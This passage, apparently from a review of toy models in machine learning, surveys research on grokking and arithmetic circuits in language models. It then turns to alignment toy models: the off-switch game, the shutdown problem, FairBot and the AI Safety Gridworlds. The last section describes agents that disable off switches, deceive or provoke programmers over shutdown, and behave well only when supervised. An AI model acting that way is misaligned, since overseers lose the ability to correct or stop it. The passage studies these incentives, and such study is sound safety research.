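During circuit formation, the network gradually relied less on memorization and more on the Fourier algorithm. Training loss stayed flat because both methods give the right answers on the training examples. Test loss stayed high because the memorized part still interfered with the answers to unseen pairs. It fell suddenly when weight decay removed the memorized part, after the network had already built the algorithm.

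These measures explain the jump well, but researchers could not have used them to forecast it, because computing either one at epoch 5,000 requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability, notes that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. The review also calls grokking the setting in which they have demonstrated this method most completely. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the change would happen, and that their measures were specific to small networks on one task.

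Their transformer generalized immediately when trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs, but did not generalize within 40,000 epochs when trained on 20 per cent or less. It never generalized without weight decay or some other restraint on the network. As the research group Google PAIR points out in an explainer, grokking occurs only when the size of the network, the amount of data and the weight decay are all about right.

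### Why generalization comes late

Knowing the algorithm does not explain why gradient descent goes on to find it after the network has fitted its training examples. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), the physicist Ziming Liu, Ouail Kitouni and colleagues gave an early answer. They argued that a network generalizes when it finds a good arrangement of its embeddings. To show this, they used an even simpler network, which adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder that outputs the answer.

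Suppose that 6 + 8 is a training example and 5 + 9 is not. If the embeddings satisfy

E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉,

the decoder receives the same total for both pairs and has to give the same answer. The network then gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. Pairs of training examples with equal sums push the embeddings towards such equalities. With enough of them, the only arrangement that satisfies them all is a row of evenly spaced points, and the network can then answer every sum.

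For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, this theory predicted a critical share of training data of about 40 per cent of the 55 possible sums. Trained networks did change sharply at about that share, but the network and the task were designed to suit the theory. The figure does not carry over to larger tables, since the transformer that added modulo 113 needed only 30 per cent of its pairs. The theory also correctly predicted that more data would shorten the delay before the network generalized, but its step counts matched real training only roughly.

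Liu and colleagues concluded that grokking results from badly chosen training settings. With a high rate of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, one of their transformers generalized in under 1,000 steps, and the delay between memorizing and generalizing disappeared.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why a network replaces a memorized solution that already works. They supposed that the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Larger scores for the right answers reduce the loss, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. If the memorizing circuit is faster to learn and the generalizing circuit is more efficient, the network first memorizes and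 then slowly comes to rely on the generalizing circuit.

A memorizing circuit has to store every additional example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows. A generalizing circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. Varma and colleagues confirmed both expectations by training some networks on random answers, which they could only memorize, and others on so much data that they used almost only the Fourier algorithm. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training set size.

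From this they predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. The first was "ungrokking". If a network that has generalized continues to train on a subset of the data smaller than the critical size, memorizing becomes the more efficient solution and the network should return to it. In the experiments, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes. They also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not change the result, and the curves for different strengths were nearly identical.

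The second effect was "semi-grokking", in which a network trained on a dataset near the critical size keeps a mixture of both circuits and generalizes only partly. The theory allowed this but did not require it. Out of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly ended that way, one of which reached a test accuracy of 83 per cent.

These results are probably the best evidence for any explanation of grokking, because they include effects that nobody had been trying to explain. The theory predicted that a critical size exists and how it behaves, but Varma and colleagues had to estimate its value from experiments. They tested semi-grokking only on addition modulo 113, and ungrokking on that and other small tasks. They expected the ideas of circuits and efficiency to apply to more realistic networks too, but many circuits would contribute in those networks, with a wide range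 of speeds and efficiencies. The sharp change in the toy model depends on having only two distinct kinds of circuit.

Their account also relies on weight decay, but the best-known run of Power and colleagues had none. Varma and colleagues suggested that gradient descent tends toward efficient circuits even without weight decay, though less strongly.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) took grokking without weight decay as evidence for a different cause. They trained a two-layer network to add modulo 23 with plain gradient descent. It grokked even though its weights grew during training, contrary to theories that attribute grokking to shrinking weights.

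Their explanation starts from the fact that a network can sometimes fit its training data while its weights hardly move from their starting values w₀. Its output is then approximately

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀),

which is a linear model built from whatever features the random starting weights happen to provide. Theorists call this lazy training. If those features suit the task badly, the network fits its training examples but fails on others. It generalizes only later, in the "rich" phase, when it changes its features.

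Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features should stay the same for longer and the delay should grow. When α is small, the network has to change its features from the start. The delay grew and shrank with α, both in their own networks and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues used, where it almost vanished at α = 0.15. Large starting weights also make training lazy. Kumar and colleagues think this is why Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, could produce or remove grokking by controlling the size of the weights.

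The theory also indicates how much data grokking requires in a simple case. To learn a quadratic function, a lazy network with D inputs needs a number of examples proportional to D², while one that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to D. Delayed generalization should therefore occur when the number of examples is between these two amounts. This gives the scale of the range but not its exact limits, and Kumar and colleagues did not predict how long the delay would last.

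The efficiency and lazy-to-rich accounts are partly compatible. Varma and colleagues could not explain why generalizing circuits develop slowly, and lazy training is a possible reason. The efficiency account explains why a network with weight decay then abandons memorization. But neither account is general. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has fixed features and so cannot pass from lazy to rich training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight size and grokking as widely observed, but the causal role of weight size as unclear.

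Within two years of the first report of grokking, groups at MIT, Harvard and Google DeepMind had published theories of it based on evidence from small networks, without waiting for a prediction to succeed in a large model. This fits the idea that surprising results attract outsiders. Nanda later made a similar point in a review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the forum post that preceded the 2023 paper, suggesting that the work had succeeded partly because people already cared about grokking for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and because a small network on a clean task was unusually easy to analyse. Nanda was proud of the work but added that people often overrate it.

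### What theorists proved in 2026

By 2026, theorists could prove some of what earlier experiments had suggested. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explained how a two-layer network without attention combines its neurons. Their proofs mainly concern neurons that square their input. Suppose such a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where the phase φ shifts the starting angle. The square contains the useful term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), along with several unwanted ones.

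In trained networks, the phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread evenly, and each neuron's output weights have twice the phase of its input weights. Most of the unwanted terms then cancel when the network adds up its neurons. For squaring neurons, the score for c at each frequency is proportional to

2 cos w(a + b − c) + cos w(2a − c) + cos w(2b − c).

For a = 5 and b = 4 modulo 7, the scores from the three frequencies add up to 5 for the correct answer, 2. The wrong answers 3 and 1, which equal 2a and 2b modulo 7, each score 1.5, and the other four each score −2. The network chooses correctly, but He and colleagues call the resulting function "flawed" because of the two false peaks.

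They also proved how a neuron comes to specialize in one frequency. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which compete during training. The frequency that starts out strongest, with its input and output phases best matched, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. This helps explain why networks with different random starting weights use different frequencies. He and colleagues extend the analysis to grokking, which they divide into memorization and two stages of generalization, with weight decay removing the remaining noise. However, most of their experiments train on the whole addition table, so there are no unseen pairs on which to test for delayed generalization.

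*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) addressed the delay more directly by proving that a network can keep every training answer correct, with its training loss almost unchanged, while its accuracy on unseen pairs rises from zero to 100 per cent. (The first author is Akash Kumar, not the Tanishq Kumar of the lazy-to-rich account.) One theorem covers every prime modulus from 101 upwards, if the network is wide enough. This confirms mathematically that a network can make the kind of progress Nanda and colleagues had measured while its training loss stays flat.

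The theorems apply only to specially constructed starting weights and an unusual training rule, in which each step has a fixed length before weight decay is applied. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did not prove that a network with ordinary random weights would reach such a state, but their experiments suggest that something similar happens. In 20 randomly started networks that learned addition modulo 31, the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent between updates 4,500 and 12,000, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent. They also fitted a new output layer to each network's features, using only the training examples. This layer reached 90 per cent accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did, so the features were good enough for accurate generalization before the network fully used them.

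These proofs show how some shallow networks can represent modular addition, how individual neurons choose their frequencies, and that generalization can improve while the training loss stays flat. They do not identify a single cause of the delay or predict its length in an ordinary transformer. In their survey of earlier work, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan still list representation learning, weight size, circuit efficiency and the lazy-to-rich transition as separate proposed explanations.

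## Whether grokking occurs in large language models

For its first two years, grokking was a finding about small networks. When Miller and colleagues listed the published experiments in October 2023, most used neural networks and data generated by a simple rule, such as arithmetic. The exceptions were not much closer to a language model. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had produced grokking on more natural data in *Omnigrok* by starting with unusually large weights. *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (Golechha, 2024) repeated their experiment on images of handwritten digits, using a three-layer network, 1,000 training images and starting weights scaled up eightfold. Adding dropout eliminated the delay in generalization.

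*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) suggests two reasons why researchers do not commonly see grokking in large language models. Models converge faster on large datasets, and developers use several techniques to prevent overfitting, whereas the toy models rely on weight decay alone. The paper conjectures that grokking still occurs in large models but is hidden, and that examining training more closely might reveal it. Testing this requires a definition of what grokking would look like in a large model.

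### Why the original definition does not carry over

Miller and colleagues measure grokking as the number of epochs between when a model reaches low error on the training set and when it reaches similarly low error on unseen examples. This measurement requires a fixed training set that the model goes through many times, and unseen examples of the same task.

Grokking is usually hard to identify during pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, point out that the model sees most texts only about once. Its loss on a text can be low before it has trained on that text, which earlier studies might have counted as generalization. The data are also mixed, so the loss on code may level off at a different time from the loss on mathematics. Developers also judge language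 models by their answers to benchmark questions, and those scores are not comparable with the training loss.

Researchers who looked for grokking in pretraining therefore had to change the definition.

### Copying random strings

Lv, Xie and colleagues made an early attempt to find grokking in language models in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024). They trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of ordinary text. At intervals they showed it 50 strings of random tokens, followed by the beginning of one of them, and checked whether it completed that string correctly. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. With dropout, it surged at 10 billion.

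Lv and colleagues found another parallel with grokking when they changed the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Copying appeared after about 38,000 updates in every case, although the model with the largest batches had by then read four times as much text as the one with the smallest. They compare this with reports that the amount of data does not affect the speed of grokking. But in the original experiments at OpenAI, training on a larger share of the table shortened the delay considerably, so the parallel is doubtful.

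A bigger problem is that copying random strings is not the task the model was trained on. The model's training loss is an average over all the text, so a flat loss does not show that the model had already learned to copy. Lv and colleagues reply that a separate measure of how well the model used earlier text had levelled off after only about 4,000 updates. They propose judging grokking by performance on tasks like theirs rather than by training loss. By that standard, almost any skill that appears late and suddenly could count as grokking.

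### Groups of training data in a larger model

Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, using ten evenly spaced checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They sampled 10,000 training texts from each of four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense and chemistry. A text counted as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its average loss per token, ℓ, always satisfied

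ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ,

where T is the final checkpoint. The loss thus had to be low and close to its final value. They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each domain, so that 20 to 25 per cent of the texts qualified before the end of training.

To measure generalization, the researchers gave each checkpoint a little extra training in following instructions and then tested it on benchmark questions. They removed the tenth of the questions that the model was most likely to have seen in pretraining. They grouped the remaining questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to consistently answer them correctly, and paired each group with training texts on similar subjects.

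They found no moment when the whole model switched from memorizing to generalizing. But in the pairs they plotted, accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model fitted later. They call this "local grokking".

Their definition of memorization is loose. In a check on the chemistry texts, they varied the threshold ε between 1.5 and 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about e⁻², or 14 per cent, whereas the toy transformers had fitted their training examples almost perfectly. The choice of ε also affects the delay, because the same text would count as memorized later under a stricter threshold. The sharp rise in accuracy is partly a result of the grouping, because if a group consists of questions that the model answers correctly from a certain checkpoint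 onwards, its accuracy has to rise by that checkpoint.

Li and colleagues have better evidence that the model was still changing internally after its loss levelled off. Each layer of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers recorded the sequence of experts that each text mainly used from layer to layer, and counted the edits needed to turn one text's sequence into another's. After the model had fitted a group of texts, their sequences kept becoming more alike. Sequences for mathematics did not steadily converge with those for code, so the model was not simply drifting towards using the same experts for everything.

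This distance could serve as a progress measure, and unlike the measures used for the toy transformer, it does not require knowing the finished algorithm. Its correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four domains. But these correlations were calculated from at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun to rise. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

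### Sentences with familiar and unfamiliar phrases

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize Li and colleagues for testing the model only after extra training, which makes it unclear whether the delay arose in pretraining. Li and colleagues had varied the size of this adjustment in one domain and found nearly the same correlations, but that does not show how the model would have behaved without it. Muckatira and colleagues also object that the earlier study had no equivalent of a validation set, and they devised one.

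The researchers used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. From each pair they took the shortest phrases that contain the contrast, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase occurred word for word in the text the model read during the experiment, they put the pair in the exposed group, which stands in for a training set. All other pairs went into the unexposed group.

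The main experiments used three training runs of a model with 60 million parameters, tested every 100 updates for the first 2,000. In five kinds of grammatical contrast, the exposed group reached 80 per cent accuracy between 100 and 900 updates before the unexposed group. Models with 35 million and 130 million parameters generally showed the same order. The researchers then divided the pairs at random 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes. For each of the five contrasts, these divisions rarely produced a lag as long as the real one in at least two runs.

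The five contrasts come from a collection of 67 datasets. Muckatira and colleagues excluded datasets that the model learned too early or never learned, those in which no short phrase captures the grammar, and those with too few exposed pairs. None of these rules required the exposed group to improve first. Six datasets remained, and the researchers left one out of the main analysis because it had no lag. The lag therefore appeared in five of the six eligible datasets, and this result may not hold for the rest of the collection.

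Word frequency could also cause the lag. Phrases that occur in a sample of text tend to contain common words, and a model probably learns the grammar of common words sooner, whether or not it was trained on the exact phrase. The random divisions do not rule this out, because they mix common and rare words in both groups.

This study is closer to the original definition of grokking than the other two because it compares seen and unseen examples of one task. But it lacks the long period of overfitting, since the model's training loss was still falling smoothly and the whole effect took place at the start of training. Muckatira and colleagues therefore call it an analogue of grokking, and they note that the grammatical rule may have appeared many times in other phrases in the training data.

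| Study | What counts as fitting the training data | What counts as generalizing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues (toy transformer) | Nearly all training examples right | Nearly all other entries in the same table right | From under 1,000 steps to almost a million |
| Lv and colleagues | Training loss levels off | Copying random strings | From 5 billion to 15 billion tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Low, stable loss on a group of texts | Consistently right answers to benchmark questions on similar subjects | Varies by group |
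| Muckatira and colleagues | 80 per cent on sentence pairs with a phrase the model has met | 80 per cent on pairs without one | 100 to 900 updates |

### Whether longer training would help

Developers are running out of high-quality text, so grokking would be valuable to them if it let a model learn more from the same text by training for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents grokking as relevant for this reason, and includes a figure in which a model short of new data eventually groks a general solution. The experiments it cites as evidence of grokking are the original ones on small arithmetic tasks.

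Long training does not always lead a model to generalize, even on arithmetic. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer with about 10.6 million parameters that trained on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million iterations. It got about 98 per cent of familiar problems right but none of the 40 held-out combinations of 5 and 7. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers that have to combine facts followed the same internal reasoning paths before and after grokking. Given enough examples of combined facts, a model that stopped training as soon as it had fitted its data did as well as one that had grokked. That result concerns models that reuse the same parameters in several layers and may not extend to ordinary transformers.

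### Whether language models add as the toy does

A large model could use the toy transformer's algorithm without ever having grokked. Researchers have found that pretrained language models represent numbers partly as angles, as the toy transformer does, but they disagree about what the models do with the angles.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.7 per cent of unseen sums correctly. When they split the model's scores for the possible answers into waves, the strongest short-period waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the wave with period 2 raises the score of every even number, and the wave with period 10 raises the score of every number that ends in 8. Long-period waves raise the scores of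 numbers near 108. They need only be roughly right, because the nearest other numbers that end in 8 are 98 and 118.

Removing waves had the expected effects. Removing the long waves from the layers of neurons reduced accuracy to 36 per cent, and the wrong answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from the attention layers reduced it to 78 per cent, and the wrong answers tended to be off by less than 6.

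These waves came from pretraining on ordinary text, not from learning to add. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from random weights, it developed no such short waves and reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached 54 per cent from random weights, but 100 per cent when they gave it a pretrained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed. The waves' periods fit decimal notation, whereas the toy transformer's frequencies depended on its random starting weights.

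Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made a stronger claim about three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, which they did not train further. They described the models' representation of a number *a* using nine values: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this representation a helix because a point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces one.

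To test it, they gave the model GPT-J a sum, replaced its representation of the first number with the helix for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer, the score rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's own representation of the new number and 6.1 when they inserted a general-purpose nine-dimensional summary of that representation. They also found that attention moves the helices of both numbers to the end of the sum, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the answer, and later layers convert it into a score for each possible answer.

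Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the toy model. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. That step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, which also starts from circles. They acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose summary on three other tasks, including integer division.

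### A collection of heuristics

Four months earlier, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had given a different account of arithmetic in four models. Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied two of them, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, others respond to different patterns, and each slightly raises the score for 158.

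The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. They had defined the types of rule themselves, and acknowledge that this may have influenced what they found.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a simple rule, and it also responds to a wave with period 2. The same is true of a neuron that responds to answers ending in 8, except that the period is 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter, but consider them part of a more complicated mechanism. The remaining disagreement is whether these neurons together carry out one algorithm. Many of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues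 found respond to ranges of values, which is hard to reconcile with a pure version of the Clock.

They also looked at how the rules developed in Pythia-6.9B. The neurons appeared gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, and the rules that survived to the end already accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the rules' contribution at each checkpoint. They found no sign of a memorizing mechanism that a general one later replaced, as happens in grokking. However, the model was already good at arithmetic at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint they analysed, so they could have missed an earlier change.

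### Popularity before confirmation

OpenAI researchers reported grokking in January 2022, and a year later Nanda and colleagues published the algorithm the toy model had learned. Zhou and colleagues found related number representations in pretrained models in June 2024. Lv and colleagues looked for delayed generalization in pretraining that September, but Li and colleagues did not do so in a model of practical size until June 2025. That same month, Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

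The main theories of grokking predate all of this work on large models, so researchers cannot have taken up grokking because it had been confirmed there. This is less clear for superposition, because evidence from language models followed within eight months.

The Fourier features support the idea that language models represent numbers partly as angles, and a defender of the confirmation explanation could count them as a prediction that came true. But they were found after grokking was already popular, and they do not concern the delay between memorizing and generalizing that made it famous. The studies of pretraining that examined this delay found effects resembling grokking only after redefining it. Researchers accepted grokking as a subject of study without establishing that it is evidence about how large models learn.

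## Gridworlds and idealized agents from alignment research, and how far they spread

Alignment researchers had been building toy models for years before grokking and superposition became popular. Many of these models concern the worry that an agent with a badly chosen goal has a reason to keep people from correcting it, because it will achieve less of that goal if they do. The off-switch game, the shutdown problem and the AI Safety Gridworlds make parts of this argument precise enough to calculate or simulate. A fourth model, from the same circle of researchers, concerns programs that cooperate after reading each other's code.

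### A robot that can disable its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the human. It can take the action at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows U, and the robot's only aim is to maximise the human's payoff.

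Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its three options have these expected values:

- acting at once, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2;
- switching itself off, 0;
- waiting for a rational human, who allows only good actions, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting beats acting by 4, the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational, and strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's choice reveals whether U is positive, and free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker.

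People make mistakes, though. If the human judges the action correctly with probability q, waiting is worth

0.6 × q × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − q) × (−10) = 10q − 4,

which is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6. Below that, the robot serves the human better, by its own calculation, by disabling the switch. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 expects 10 from acting and 10q from waiting, so it has no reason to wait for anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building machines that are uncertain about their objectives. They also give a case in which deferring would be foolish: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

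Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any belief about U and any pattern of human error. In their formula, the value of waiting is the expected gain from good actions that the human allows, plus the expected loss from bad actions that the human wrongly allows. (The theorem as printed weights the loss by the probability that the human judges a bad action correctly. The proof uses the probability of a mistake, which is the version that gives 10q − 4.)

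A designer could make the robot so uncertain that it always waits, but it would then be of little use, and this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The game also has only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide.

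Later versions of the game relax other assumptions. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting a user's files that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code works on, but only the user knows which version is running. In some cases, the assistant then does best by acting without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reproduces the original result for a rational human and proves that with a less rational one, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

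Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the off-switch game in 2017 in the main track of IJCAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. This conflicts with a strict version of the shared-training explanation, because nobody trains anything in the game. But some of the later work came from people close to the subject. Marcus Hutter, who defined the ideal agent AIXI, and Tom Everitt, who also worked on the AI Safety Gridworlds, co-wrote the 2017 extension. The 2025 paper's warning that AI systems built without a measure of uncertainty risk disabling their off switches is based on the mathematics of the game rather than on tests of such systems.

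### The shutdown problem

Two years before the off-switch game appeared at IJCAI, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that uncertainty about goals was not enough to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Their counterexample is an agent whose makers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain about how to satisfy people and not about whether that is the right goal. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's aim really is the human's payoff.

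Soares and colleagues studied an agent that chooses one action before its programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button and another afterward, which may be to shut down. The programmers want to combine two utility functions, one for normal work and one that rewards shutting down, so that the agent shuts down when they press the button and otherwise does its normal work. They also want an agent that neither prevents nor causes the press and ensures that any new agents it builds also obey the button.

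The obvious combination is to use the first function if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does. Suppose that normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth c, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. By giving up work worth 1, the agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. The expected values are:

- leaving the programmers alone, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c;
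- making a press less likely, 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c;
- making a press more likely, 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c.

If c is below 7.75, the agent does best by preventing the press, perhaps by deceiving the programmers. If c is above 10.25, it does best by provoking a press, perhaps by doing something alarming. The less the agent loses by manipulating the programmers, the closer c has to be to 10 to avoid both incentives. The value of normal work may also change as the agent learns more.

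Soares and colleagues therefore considered a correction that adjusts itself. When someone presses the button, the agent receives the shutdown utility plus

f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a],

where a is its first action and E stands for the expected value. Whatever the agent does first, it now expects the same total with or without a press. It has no reason to pay anything to change the chance of a press, and it still shuts down when the press comes.

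The correction fails in two other ways. First, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey the button, because the correction makes up for everything the agent loses in a shutdown. Second, an agent can have an incentive to get its own button pressed when an outcome is bad. Suppose the normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected normal utility given no press is then 10, and the correction also gives the agent 10 after a press, so the agent builds the arm.

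This hand-specified agent produces a result few readers would guess from its definition, as one would expect from French and Murphy's defence of thought experiments. Soares and colleagues call the shutdown problem a toy model. They did not solve it and described it as "wide-open".

The paper appeared in a workshop on AI and ethics at the 2015 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, as MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced. The people who built on it mostly worked on AI safety, including the makers of the off-switch game and the gridworlds. It also reached philosophers. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, considers AI systems whose goal is to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such systems might manipulate people into shutting them down, and Goldstein argues that they need not.

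### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Game theorists have long studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. One simple program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate and no opponent can exploit them, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that this cooperation is fragile, because adding an irrelevant comment to one program makes the other defect. Simulating the opponent does not work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

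Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used proof instead of simulation. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but only cooperation can happen:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
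2. FairBot cooperates whenever P has a proof, so arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from the 1950s, says that whenever arithmetic can prove such a statement about P, it can also prove P.
4. P therefore has a proof, FairBot finds it, and both copies cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it would gain more by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, keeps FairBot's condition for cooperating and must also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with the program that always cooperates. Two of the authors wrote software that checked the results.

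FairBot as defined has unlimited time to search for proofs. Barasz and colleagues explain that a version with a limit on proof length also works if the limit is high enough. Andrew Critch proved a more general result for limited agents in the 2016 paper, which addresses game theorists and logicians.

The venues match that audience. According to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a version of the FairBot paper appeared in a 2014 AAAI workshop on multi-agent interaction, and Critch's result appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Machine learning researchers have made some use of the idea, but they came to it late. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning, derives FairBot's cooperation in an appendix, almost twelve years after the original.

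FairBot is a difficult case for the surprise explanation. Barasz and colleagues called Löb's theorem a surprising tool, and their result contradicts the common belief that rational players must defect in a single game. If surprise were enough, machine learning researchers should have taken more interest. The shared-training explanation fits this case better, because researchers who train networks have nothing to measure in a theorem about proofs in arithmetic.

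### Nine small worlds with hidden scores

The AI Safety Gridworlds are a fairer test of that explanation, because Leike and colleagues trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents in them. No grid is larger than ten by ten cells. In most of the worlds, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. In four of the nine worlds, the reward the agent sees is the same as the score the designers care about, and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a lake of lava that shifts after training. In the other five, the reward omits something that the designers' hidden score includes.

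One of these five is the absent supervisor. The agent has a short path to the goal that crosses a yellow tile and a long path that avoids it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether one is there. The agent loses 30 points of visible reward for stepping on the tile only if the supervisor is present. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points either way, because the designers want the agent to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives scores for this world that imply the short path takes three steps and the long one nine. These lengths give the following averages.

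| Policy | Average visible reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short path | 32 | 17 |
| Take the long path only when the supervisor is present | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the long path | 41 | 41 |

An agent that maximizes the visible reward will therefore behave well only under supervision.

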